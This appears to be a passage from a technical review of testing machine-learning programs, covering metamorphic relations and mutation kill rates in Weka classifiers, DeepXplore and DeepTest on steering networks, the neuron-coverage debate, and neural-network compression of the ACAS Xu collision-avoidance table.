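Xie and colleagues ran 300 random inputs through each mutant and killed 19 of 24 nearest-neighbour mutants and 20 of 26 naive Bayes mutants. They judged three of the five nearest-neighbour survivors and four of the six naive Bayes survivors to be equivalent under their tests. Excluding these raises both kill rates to about 91%. This is generous, because the tests never ran the altered line in the three nearest-neighbour mutants and so could not have detected the change.

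Dwarakanath and colleagues reported catching 71% of bugs on average in two image classifiers, a support vector machine for handwritten digits and a deep network for colour photographs. Their metamorphic relations killed all six usable mutants of the digit program and 8 of the network's 16. The researchers counted the digit mutants twice, once for each kernel, which gives (6 + 6 + 8) / (6 + 6 + 16) = 20/28, or 71%. Counting each mutant once gives 14 of 22, or 64%. All six digit mutants also contain the same mistake, reading the class label from the wrong column of the data file, so they are nearly the same bug.

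Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, tested the same version of Weka's nearest-neighbour classifier with the same 11 relations. They killed only 105 of 709 mutants whose altered lines the tests did reach.

| Study | Program | Killed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Nearest neighbour | 19 of 24 | 79% |
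| Xie and colleagues | Naive Bayes | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| Dwarakanath and colleagues | Support vector machine | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Dwarakanath and colleagues | Deep network | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Saha and Kanewala | Nearest neighbour | 105 of 709 | 15% |

### Why the results differ so much

The gap between the two nearest-neighbour results is too large to be explained by chance, even though the 79% result comes from only 24 mutants and has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 60% to 91%. Saha and Kanewala attribute the gap to the choice of mutants. They say the limited set of code changes that Xie and colleagues used did not represent the faults the program could contain.

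But Saha and Kanewala's figures are hard to reconcile. They took 609 mutants from one mutation tool, MuJava, and 100 from another, Major. In a separate experiment with 100 mutants from each tool, they reported kill rates of 43.6% for MuJava and 35.1% for Major. If about 35 of the 105 mutants killed came from Major, only about 70 of MuJava's 609 were killed, or 11.5%. A random sample of 100 MuJava mutants should then yield about 11 or 12 kills, not 44.

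They also found lower kill rates with 400 and 600 mutants than with 100, and concluded that the relations become less effective as mutants are added. But the expected kill rate of a random sample doesn't depend on its size, so something else must have differed between the runs. The 14.8% figure is therefore uncertain, although even 44% is well below the earlier result.

Whether a relation detects a bug also depends on how well the two match. Reordering the features killed every digit mutant, because a program that takes the label from the wrong column reads a different label once the columns move. The same relation killed only 4 of the 24 nearest-neighbour mutants. Rescaling the data killed none of those 24 but 18 of the 26 naive Bayes mutants. A kill rate therefore applies to a particular combination of program, relations and planted bugs, and is of little use for predicting results on a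 different program.

Detection also depends on the number of inputs. One nearest-neighbour mutant broke the class-removal relation on 4.67% of pairs, and broke the only other relation that exposed it even less often. Testing the class-removal relation on ten pairs would miss the bug about 62% of the time (0.9533¹⁰ ≈ 0.62), whereas 300 pairs would almost certainly catch it.

### Retraining and random seeds

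Testers can run relations thousands of times on nearest-neighbour programs because these need no lengthy training. Deep networks do, which makes them harder to test this way. Dwarakanath and colleagues tested ResNet-32, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. One relation reorders the red, green and blue values in all training and test images. Another rotates or flips every image in the same way.

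These relations are not exact. The network's first layer multiplies the three colour values by weights and adds the products. If the colours change places, moving the weights in the same way restores the sum, so an equally good network exists for the altered data, but training may not find it. Training starts from the same random weights as before, but the colours are now in a different order, which has the same effect as training on the original data from different random weights.

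The researchers therefore measured how much the test loss, a measure of prediction error, varied between the versions of the data. They counted a mutant as killed if the standard deviation of the loss exceeded 9 at any stage of training. For the unaltered program, the standard deviation reached at most 4.8 in their checks. Any threshold from 5 to 9 gives the same eight kills, but two of the killed mutants reached only 9.1, so a threshold of 10 would have given only six kills.

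Fixing the random seed made repeated runs identical on a CPU but not on a GPU, which developers normally use for deep networks. It also does not remove the effect of rearranging the data. A useful control would be to train the unaltered program on the original data with many different seeds and measure how much the loss varies. Differences within that range would not be evidence of a bug.

Training time is the other obstacle. Testing one mutant with both relations takes 13 training runs: one on the original images, five with other colour orders and seven with other rotations and flips. Each run took about 10 hours on a tenth of the data. With all the data, each run would have taken 105 hours, and all 13 would have taken eight weeks. Newer hardware is faster, but developers now also train much larger models.

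Two other relations take less computation because they test the trained network without retraining it. The program subtracts each image's average value and divides by its standard deviation, so multiplying every pixel by the same positive number or normalising the image beforehand must not change the answer. Together these relations killed two mutants, including one that the retraining relations had missed.

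One of the killed mutants has a flipped sign, the kind of bug that other researchers planted in a heart disease model described later. It subtracts the penalty for large weights from the loss instead of adding it, and so rewards large weights. All four mutants that altered the network's structure survived, which is unsurprising because a network with a slightly different structure can learn equally well from images with reordered colours.

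### What an accuracy score would have shown

Xie and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the killed mutants by ten-fold cross-validation on simulated data with five classes. This procedure splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats until it has tested on every part. Where the classes were easiest to separate, the original programs misclassified less than 0.1% of examples.

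Of the 39 killed mutants, 24 misclassified about 40% or more, so any developer who looked at the score would have noticed. The other 15 misclassified less than 5.5%, and six of them had the same error rate as the original to two decimal places. One nearest-neighbour mutant matched the original on all three kinds of simulated data, including the harder ones. Xie and colleagues listed these scores only for mutants that the relations had killed, so the comparison cannot show how many bugs the relations miss but a score would catch.

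Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Manifesting Bugs in Machine Learning Code*, planted bugs in Weka and looked for changes in performance. According to the survey by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 8% to 40% of the non-equivalent mutants were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, shows a similar pattern. Leotta, Olianas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Implementation Bugs Affect the Results of Machine Learning Algorithms?*, planted bugs in two of its classifiers and ran them on nine data sets. About two thirds of the bugs had no effect on the results. Many of these were harmless on the data used, for instance because the program never ran the altered line. More worryingly, about 1% of the bugs badly damaged predictions, but only on particular data sets. A developer who tested on one of the other data sets would have seen a normal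 score.

Jia, Zhong and colleagues, in *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, made 1,832 faulty versions of a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative, including versions with bugs in the underlying libraries. About 60% ran to the end without an error message. In most of these, the change in accuracy was not statistically significant. The team ran each version only once, so it could easily have missed a small but real loss of accuracy.

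Combining accuracy checks with other checks helps catch planted bugs. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) describes a tool that writes checks for notebooks, the documents in which data scientists mix code and results. Checks on model performance alone achieved a mutation score of 0.37 on 2,216 code mutants, and all the tool's checks together achieved 0.56.

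### Do planted bugs resemble real ones?

Mutation analysis assumes that competent programmers make small slips, such as typing the wrong operator. Jia and colleagues cite an early study in which real faults also produced 85% of the corrupted program states that mutants produced, but they still regard it as an open question whether mutants and real faults behave alike. They also point out that studies of real bugs are biased too, because they include only bugs that somebody noticed. A bug that leaves accuracy almost unchanged may never be reported.

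The real defects that Xie and colleagues reported in Weka were different from slips of this kind. Before planting any bugs, they ran their relations on the original naive Bayes code and found several violations. One occurred because Weka rounds each value of a feature to a multiple of the average gap between its training values. For training values of 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the gap is 2.67, so Weka rounds a query value of 6 to 5.33. If the tester adds 1 to every value, Weka rounds the new query value of 7 to 8, but the training values round to the same numbers as before. This moves the query relative to the training data, although the shift should not affect the result.

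Another violation came from how Weka estimates how common each class is. It adds one to every count, so with eight training examples and six possible classes, a class with no examples gets a probability of 1/14, about 7%. Xie and colleagues called this a defect because Weka sometimes predicted a class absent from the training data. But many statisticians add one deliberately, to avoid ruling out a class on little evidence. The violation proves that Weka departs from the textbook formula, but a person still has to decide whether that is a mistake.

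A tool that swaps operators would be unlikely to create either problem, because both arose from a design decision spread over several lines. The relations still exposed them, which is better evidence that the method works on real software than any of the kill rates. Nobody knows how many other defects that version of Weka contained, so the percentage detected is unknown.

### Finding relations automatically

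All three kill-rate studies used relations that people had worked out by hand. This requires knowledge of both the algorithm and the program, and it limits how widely testers use the method. In their 2026 survey, Zheng and colleagues describe language models that generate candidate relations from requirements, documentation or source code. Other models generate the code that transforms the inputs, and some run the whole cycle of generating, executing and refining tests. Someone must still check that each candidate relation is valid. For example, the relation "removing another class does not change the answer" produces false alarms in a nearest-neighbour program with k = 7, although it sounds right for any classifier.

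In *NOETHER*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive relations from mathematics instead. An expert first describes the structures that a family of programs shares, such as symmetry or order, and an algorithm turns the description into patterns for relations. For neural networks whose output should not depend on an image's orientation, this approach produces tests that rotate the input. It can also be used to predict which bugs the relations will miss. Li and colleagues predicted that one group of relations would miss bugs that preserve the way outputs scale with inputs, and their experiments confirmed this.

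The derivation is incomplete because it cannot produce at least two valid relations from reactor physics. The pilot test on real faults in the style of an existing deep learning benchmark covered only five cases. Even if all five had favoured the new relations, a two-sided sign test would have given p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

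## Steering networks tested with altered road images

A steering network takes an image from a camera at the front of a car and returns a steering angle. Developers train it on recordings of people driving and use the driver's steering angle as the label for each frame. The label is only a guide, since a person can take the same bend safely at slightly different angles.

Two papers founded the systematic testing of these networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searched for images on which several networks disagree. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) added rain, fog, blur and other changes to road images and checked whether the steering angle stayed close to the human driver's. Unlike the metamorphic relations for classifier code, which followed from the algorithm, the relations here depend on human judgement, for example that fog does not change how a road bends. Both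 papers also used neuron coverage, a measure of how much of a network the tests exercise, but researchers still disagree about how useful it is.

### Making several networks disagree

DeepXplore needs at least two networks that do the same job. Let Fₖ(x)[c] be the probability that network k gives to class c for image x. The program starts from an unlabelled image that every network puts in the same class c, and picks one network j at random. It then changes the image to increase

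Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x).

The first term keeps the other networks predicting class c, and the second pushes network j away from it. The third raises the output fₙ of a unit that no earlier test has activated. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ control the balance between the terms. The program calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the total fastest. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process until the networks disagree. Training uses a similar calculation but adjusts the parameters instead of the image.

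Without limits, this search could produce images that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only certain changes, such as making the whole image lighter or darker, covering part of it with a small rectangle, or scattering black specks over it like dirt on a lens. The counts below come from lighting changes alone.

DeepXplore tested 15 networks on five data sets, including handwritten digits, Android apps and PDF files. Three were steering networks based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design and trained on about 100,000 frames released by Udacity, an online education company. Starting from 2,000 images, its search found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements in its runs on the three steering networks. In one published example, a network steers left along the road in the original image but right, towards a guardrail, in a slightly darker copy.

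The program kept altering each image until the networks disagreed, so these figures are not error rates. They show that almost any road image can be altered to make the networks disagree, but not how often they would disagree on images a camera recorded. Even when the networks disagree, both steering angles may be safe.

The method misses any error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought shared errors unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently, but their own three steering networks had a common base design and the same training data. The search can also fail to find disagreements between nearly identical networks. It found none in 1,000 steps for two digit classifiers whose training sets of 60,000 images differed by one image. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, it needed 257 steps on average.

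Pei and colleagues reported high held-out scores for the steering networks, from 99.91% to 99.96%. They calculated each score as one minus the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared difference between the network's angle and the driver's. This formula can make a network look more accurate than it is when the angles are small numbers. For example, if every angle in a recording were within 0.1 of straight ahead, a network that always answered "straight ahead" would score at least 99%.

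### Adding rain and fog

DeepTest tests one network at a time. Tian and colleagues chose Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a public Udacity competition. They shifted, enlarged, sheared, rotated and blurred the images and raised their contrast and brightness, mostly with ten settings for each change, such as rotations from 3 to 30 degrees. They added rain and fog with Photoshop filters and used a search program to produce further images by combining two changes at a time.

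The simplest metamorphic relation would require the same angle before and after the change. This would raise many false alarms, so Tian and colleagues allowed a tolerance. Let θ̂ᵢ be the driver's angle for frame i, θₒᵢ the network's angle for the original image and θₜᵢ its angle for the altered one. The relation is

(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig, where MSE_orig = (1/n) Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)².

The network's error on an altered image may be up to λ times its average squared error on the originals. A larger λ makes the test more lenient.

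Unlike the lidar test of Apollo, this relation needs labels, because it compares the network's angle for the altered image with the driver's angle, not with the network's output for the original image. The metamorphic part is the assumption that the driver's angle is still right after the change. As a result, a frame that the network already got badly wrong can count as a failure in rain even if the rain made no difference.

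### How the tolerance determines the number of errors

Tian and colleagues scaled the steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the car's maximum. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06. If that figure uses the same scale, λ = 5 allows a deviation of √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. The table gives the number of errors across all three networks at four tolerances.

| λ | Error allowed for Chauffeur | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined changes |
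|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 2 | 9° | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 | 1,026 |
| 5 | 14° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 19° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

The paper's headline figure of 6,339 errors is the total for λ = 5. The total would have been 39,690 at λ = 1 and 3,464 at λ = 10. Most of the difference comes from the simple changes, whose error count falls from over 23,000 to 3. The paper doesn't link λ = 5 to an error that would take a car out of its lane, so the headline figure doesn't directly show how many of the errors would be dangerous.

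The fog results are sturdier. Even at λ = 10, 2,801 foggy images still break the relation, so many of those errors were large. Most came from one network:

| Network | MSE on original images | Error allowed at λ = 5 | Errors in fog | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 12.5° | 4,112 | 4,854 |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 13.7° | 201 | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 17.7° | 135 | 393 |

Rambo had the best score on the original images and by far the most errors on the altered ones. This is partly because the relation bases each network's tolerance on its own MSE, so a more accurate network faces a stricter test. But Rambo and Chauffeur had nearly the same tolerance, and Rambo still made 20 times as many errors in fog. A developer choosing between them by held-out score would have picked Rambo without discovering this weakness.

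Fog may cause errors in Rambo because the model's input is the difference between consecutive images. Fog lowers contrast, which would shrink those differences. Adding the same brightness to every image would leave them almost unchanged, and Rambo made only 15 errors with added brightness, compared with Chauffeur's 97. Tian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Both founding experiments tested the networks on recorded frames rather than in a moving car, so the networks' steering angles had no effect on the next frame. The danger of a steering error, like that of a missed obstacle, depends on how long it lasts, which neither experiment measured. The claim that these errors could be fatal is therefore an inference from still images.

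### False alarms

Some changes to a road image, such as rotating it by 30 degrees or shifting it far to one side, may make the driver's original steering angle wrong. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors from a simple change only if the network's mean squared error on all images altered that way stayed within 0.03 of its error on the original images.

This filter can discard failures that the test should find. A high MSE may mean that the correct angle has changed, but it may also mean that the network handles the altered image badly. If a network failed on every slightly rotated image, the filter would remove all of those failures and the test would report no rotation errors.

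The researchers then inspected the reported errors by eye and judged 130 of the 6,339 to be false alarms, about 2%. The share was 8% for simple changes (27 of 330), 6% for combined changes, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. They knew which images their own tool had flagged and described the inspection as subjective. Independent assessors who saw the images without the network's answers would have given a more reliable figure.

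### Retraining on failing images

Both teams used their test images as new training data. Tian and colleagues made rainy and foggy versions of a recording, added a random 66% of them to Epoch's training data and tested the retrained network on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original images.

The small gain on the original images suggests that learning to drive in fog did not make the network worse at ordinary driving. However, the training and test images came from the same recording and were altered with the same Photoshop filters. With a random split, a test frame can come a fraction of a second after a training frame. The result shows that Epoch can learn these filters on this road, but real fog may look different.

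Pei and colleagues retrained only their digit classifiers. They added 100 images on which the networks had disagreed and used the majority's answer as the label, which avoided labeling by hand. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to fool a network). Majority labels carry the same risk as the comparison itself, because the majority can be wrong. If two of three networks misclassify an image, retraining on their label trains the third to make the same mistake.

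They also used disagreements to find bad training data. They relabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones, trained a second classifier on the result and searched for images that the two classifiers labelled differently. They identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images by looking for the training images most similar to these. The experiment needed a clean copy of the data for comparison, which a developer with a real labelling problem would not have.

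### Neuron coverage

Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. A test cannot expose a bug in a line it never runs, so low coverage can leave bugs undetected. Pei and colleagues found this measure useless for neural networks. Ten random images were enough to run every line of code in each network they tested, because the same few lines process every image. Images differ instead in which units they activate.

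They therefore proposed counting units. Let N be the set of units in a network, T a set of test inputs, out(n, x) the output of unit n for input x, and t a threshold. Then

neuron coverage = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

With an activation threshold of t = 0.75, the ten images that reached 100% code coverage in the steering networks reached only 2.5% to 3.9% neuron coverage. Neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron responds to some learned feature, so an inactive neuron represents an untested part of the learned behaviour.

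Pei and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts images into faces and cars. It might mistake a clown for a car because a red nose activates both a "nose" unit and a "red" unit, a combination that ordinary test images rarely produce. Neuron coverage would not reveal this gap in the tests. An ordinary face activates the "nose" unit and a red car activates the "red" unit, so those two images cover both units even though neither activates both at once.

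Full coverage was also easy to reach. DeepXplore needed only 12 starting images and about 12 seconds to activate every unit in each steering network, excluding the fully connected layers near the output, where some units were very hard to activate. Once a dozen images and their altered copies reach 100%, testers can't use coverage to decide what to test next.

The evidence that coverage improves the search was weak. In three trials on handwritten digits, adding the coverage term raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues argued that the disagreements were more diverse, but they measured diversity by how much each image had changed from its starting image, which shows larger changes but not necessarily a wider range of faults.

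DeepTest used coverage to choose combinations of changes. Its search kept a combination if it activated new units, and prioritized that combination's changes when altering the same image again. For the part of Chauffeur that processes images, 100 original images covered 46% of units, 7,000 altered copies covered 75%, and 254 images chosen by the search covered 88%. The search therefore raised coverage efficiently. If the 820 errors in the table came from the same chosen images, 1,339 in all, about 61% of them broke the relation. However, stacking several changes may by itself cause that many failures, so an equal number of random combinations would have been a useful control.

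Rambo's results give a reason to doubt coverage as a measure of how well a network has been tested. The 100 original images already covered 97% of the units in Rambo's largest part, which contains 71% of its units. A tester who relied on coverage would have thought that part almost fully tested before anyone added fog to the images.

### Does coverage predict faults?

Other researchers soon proposed refinements of neuron coverage:

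| Criterion | What a test must do to add coverage |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Push a unit's output above a threshold |
| k-multisection coverage | Put a unit's output in a new section of its range |
| Boundary coverage | Push a unit's output outside its expected range |
| Strong activation coverage | Push a unit's output above that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make a unit one of the k most active in its layer |
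| Surprise coverage | Produce activations that differ from those in training by a new amount |

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021), Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues compared these criteria and two versions of surprise coverage on image classifiers. They drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether sets with higher coverage revealed more faults. They tested 210 configurations, combining seven criteria, six pairings of network and data set, and five set sizes.

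A classifier may get 50 similar images wrong for a single reason, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by appearance and by the mistake made, and counted each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% to 69% of the rest of that group, but only 28% to 30% of the images in other groups.

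They concluded that coverage was not correlated with faults. Some configurations showed significant correlations, but without a consistent pattern. For LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, neuron coverage was correlated with faults in sets of 400 and 1,000 images but not in smaller ones. For LeNet-1, a similar network, it was not correlated at any size. Boundary coverage on LeNet-1 had a correlation of −0.30 in sets of 100 images and +0.32 in sets of 200. With 210 tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about ten significant results.

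This is strong evidence against using coverage to choose among ordinary photographs. It bears less on DeepTest, which used coverage to guide the creation of altered images. None of the networks steered a car. The test sets were also all random samples from the same pool, so they probably differed little in coverage, which makes any real relationship harder to detect.

### Neural Coverage and the 2026 critique

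In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement called Neural Coverage. They objected that a threshold throws away most of the information in a unit's output, since 0.76 and 7.6 both count as active. They also pointed out that units in a layer work together, whereas neuron coverage treats them separately. Their criterion measures how widely the outputs vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m units, it is

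NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the outputs of units i and j over the test set, and cov(i, i) is the variance of unit i. The values for all layers are then added up. The criterion needs no threshold and met all eight design requirements that Yuan and colleagues had set for it.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argued that a measure based on the variance of unit outputs is not a coverage criterion. Adding a test should never reduce coverage, because the earlier tests have still run. But suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one unit. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance, and therefore the measured coverage, to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

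Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this and updated the value only when a test increased it. Kim and colleagues replied that the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the value is 100 and the other two tests don't change it, but if +5 and −5 come first, it rises from 25 to 62.5. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest value was between 0.8% and 10.4% below the highest, depending on the network and data set. This difference is much smaller than in the four-test example, but it could still change the ranking of two similar test sets.

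Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. The last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every network tested, even though the criterion is meant to reflect all layers. Summing covariances loses information about how units are related, because very different patterns can have the same sum.

Yuan and colleagues defended neural network coverage by arguing that code coverage is the wrong standard for it. They said the two are not directly comparable and that testers should try to make the network's coverage as high as possible. Kim and colleagues accept that maximizing Neural Coverage can be useful inside a program that generates tests, and they did not object to Yuan and colleagues' experiment using it to guide changes to images.

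Yuan et al. and Kim et al. disagree mainly about what evidence shows that a test set is good. Yuan et al. assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than images with small adversarial changes that leave the network's answers the same, and Neural Coverage was the only measure that ranked them this way. Kim et al. tested the assumption on 101 mutants, which were networks with deliberately planted faults. The ordinary images killed 44 mutants and the altered ones killed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it does not support the assumption that they are worse.

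Kim and colleagues also defend coverage against a common criticism. A single test that exposes a bug covers very little code, and a thorough set of tests may expose no bugs, so nobody should expect coverage and fault detection to match closely. Coverage is useful because it shows what remains untested. A programmer can read an untested line of code, but the meaning of an untested unit in a network is usually unknown, so the tester has no obvious next test to write.

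### Measuring the inputs instead

A tester can avoid these problems by measuring how varied the test images are and ignoring the network's internal values. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend geometric diversity. They run each image through a separate, ready-made network that describes it with a list of numbers, and put the lists for a test set S into the rows of a matrix V. Then

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ),

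which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Similar images have rows that point in similar directions, so the volume is small. Two identical images make it zero. The tester does not have to run the network under test or have access to its parameters.

In their experiment, geometric diversity correlated significantly with faults in all 30 configurations, which was not true of any coverage criterion. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.25 and 0.39. Squaring these values suggests that diversity accounts for roughly 6% to 15% of the variation in how test sets rank by faults.

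The result also depends on how one counts faults. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted misclassified images, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the count. They also used the same image descriptions to measure diversity and to group the mistakes, so a varied test set might contain mistakes from more groups for that reason alone. To check this, they grouped all images, correctly classified or not, and found no positive link between the number of these groups in a test set and the number of faults, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

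Diversity has no single definition either. Kim and colleagues cite a method that divides images into clusters and counts how many clusters a test set covers. By this measure, 40 well-chosen images represented all 10,000 in a standard test set. A road safety engineer would want a measure based on weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users. The operational design domain already lists these conditions.

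### Are the generated images valid?

An error on an altered image matters only if the image could occur and its label is still correct. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2023) examined five test generators on three image classification tasks, using two automated checks and 220 human assessors. The automated checks accepted 84% of the generated images as valid, but the images did not always keep their expected label. The checks agreed with the human assessors in 78% of cases.

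A realistic-looking image can still produce a false alarm if the alteration changes its correct label, as when a handwritten 6 is rotated into a 9. Checking realism would not catch this, so testers also need to check the label, at least on a sample.

Trying to raise neuron coverage can make test images less valid. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which increasing coverage led to less natural images and sometimes fewer detected faults.

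### Generated scenes, traffic rules and simulation

Photoshop filters treat a scene as a flat picture, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and rain also wets the road and changes its reflections. Generative models learn such effects from examples. *DeepRoad* (2018) used a generative model to turn ordinary road images into snowy and rainy ones, then tested steering networks from the same Udacity competition on them. Newer models produce video. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British self-driving company Wayve, generates matching video for several cameras and lets users specify the weather, road layout and movements of other vehicles.

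Video suits networks like Rambo and Chauffeur, which use several frames at once and so need weather that looks consistent from one frame to the next. It also creates a new source of false alarms, because a generative model can move a lane marking or remove a distant car while adding snow, and the tester may not notice. The label problem that Riccio and Tonella found in single images then extends to every frame.

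*AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract metamorphic relations from traffic rules. One model analyses a recorded scene, the system retrieves a relation that fits it, and image generation tools produce the follow-up test. AutoMT found up to about a fifth more violations than the methods it was compared with. Traffic rules also provide relations that DeepTest lacked. DeepTest required the steering to stay the same in rain, whereas a rule about driving in bad weather implies that the car should slow down. A network that ignores rain completely would therefore pass DeepTest's check but fail one based on this rule.

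Such relations are as vague as the rules they are based on. "Slow down" gives a direction but no amount, so someone still has to choose a threshold. The DeepTest results show how much can depend on that choice.

Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used the CARLA simulator to search for driving scenarios, and changes to them, that make a complete driving system violate a metamorphic relation. Their program found more severe and more varied violations than the methods they compared it with. Because the simulated car responds to each decision, a tester can see whether a wrong steering angle disappears in the next frame or takes the car out of its lane.

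## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a system that tells a drone when to turn away from another aircraft. Engineers computed a table of the best advice for 120 million situations, and researchers trained neural networks to copy it. Testers can use the table as an oracle and check the networks' answers against it directly. It is a much better reference than the human driver's angle used for steering networks, which is only a rough guide to the right answer.

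ACAS Xu is part of the ACAS X family of systems. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb or descend and is the intended successor to TCAS, which large airliners must carry today. After a fatal mid-air collision near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB recommended that US regulators require ACAS X, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. A bill summarised by the House Transportation Committee (2026) would require aircraft that must carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa.

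### A table computed by optimisation

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table, which represents an encounter by seven values: the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Of the five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" means no action is needed, and the other four are left or right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second). The table holds a score for each advisory in each situation, and the system gives the advisory with the best score.

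No training produced these scores. Engineers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next state s′ depends, partly by chance, on the current state s and the advisory a. Each step earns a reward R, which is very low for a collision and slightly reduced for an alert. Dynamic programming then finds the scores Q that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

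where the sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the next advisories. The resulting advice is the best available under the model, but real aircraft may not behave as the model assumes.

The full table is hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to just over two gigabytes, but a version for older flight computers would have to be under about 120 megabytes.

### Copying the table into networks

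Julian and colleagues trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to return the table's five scores for any situation. It takes up only 2.4 megabytes. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, the network matched the table's advisory in only 72% to 74% of the situations that called for a turn. The best and second-best scores are often close, so a small error can reverse their order. The researchers increased the penalty for errors that could change the choice of advisory, and agreement rose to 90% to 94%.

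They then compared the finished network with the table at all 120 million entries. The two gave different advisories at 2.02% of entries, or about 2.4 million. This is a complete count, so it has no sampling error, unlike a held-out score, but it covers only the situations listed in the table. Between entries, the table-based system uses the nearest entry's scores, whereas the network's scores change smoothly.

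Evaluating a single large network took 50 times as long as looking up the table. Julian and colleagues replaced that network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories.

### Why a close match does not settle safety

A network can match the lookup table in 98% of situations overall but far less often when the drone has to turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the networks it examined agreed with the table in only about 57% to 70% of situations requiring a turn, depending on the network.

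A mismatch is not always dangerous, though. The network may turn the drone a second earlier than the table would, or turn it weakly where the table specifies a strong turn. Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The probability per encounter was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the large network, so the network did better than the table it approximates. If every encounter counted equally, these figures represent about 232 and 191 near collisions. The difference is about two standard errors for independent runs, so chance may explain part of it.

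The small networks did worse at first. By then, engineers had revised the table, and the researchers ran 10 million encounters with each version:

| System | Near collisions per encounter | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.70% |
| First small networks | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.75% |
| After removing a sudden penalty from the training data | 1.564 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.35% |
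| After also training for in-flight adjustments | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.14% |

The last improvement corrected a fault that comparison with the table had not revealed. In flight, the system adjusts the scores before choosing an advisory, for example to stop strong turns from ending too early. The researchers had tested the networks against the unadjusted table, which was the wrong reference because the aircraft never uses it alone. The networks matched its advice well, but their training had widened the gap between the best score and the others, so an adjustment that changed the table's choice often left the network's choice unchanged.

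In these simulations, the final networks were about as safe as the table. They had about 1% fewer near collisions, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and slightly more reversals.

Engineers can also store the table's advice for regions where a network is unreliable and use it there. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents this design as a way to certify neural networks. The stored entries use some of the memory that the network saved. If the network and stored entries together reproduce the table exactly, they also reproduce the near collisions that happen with it.

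### Proving a property of one advisory

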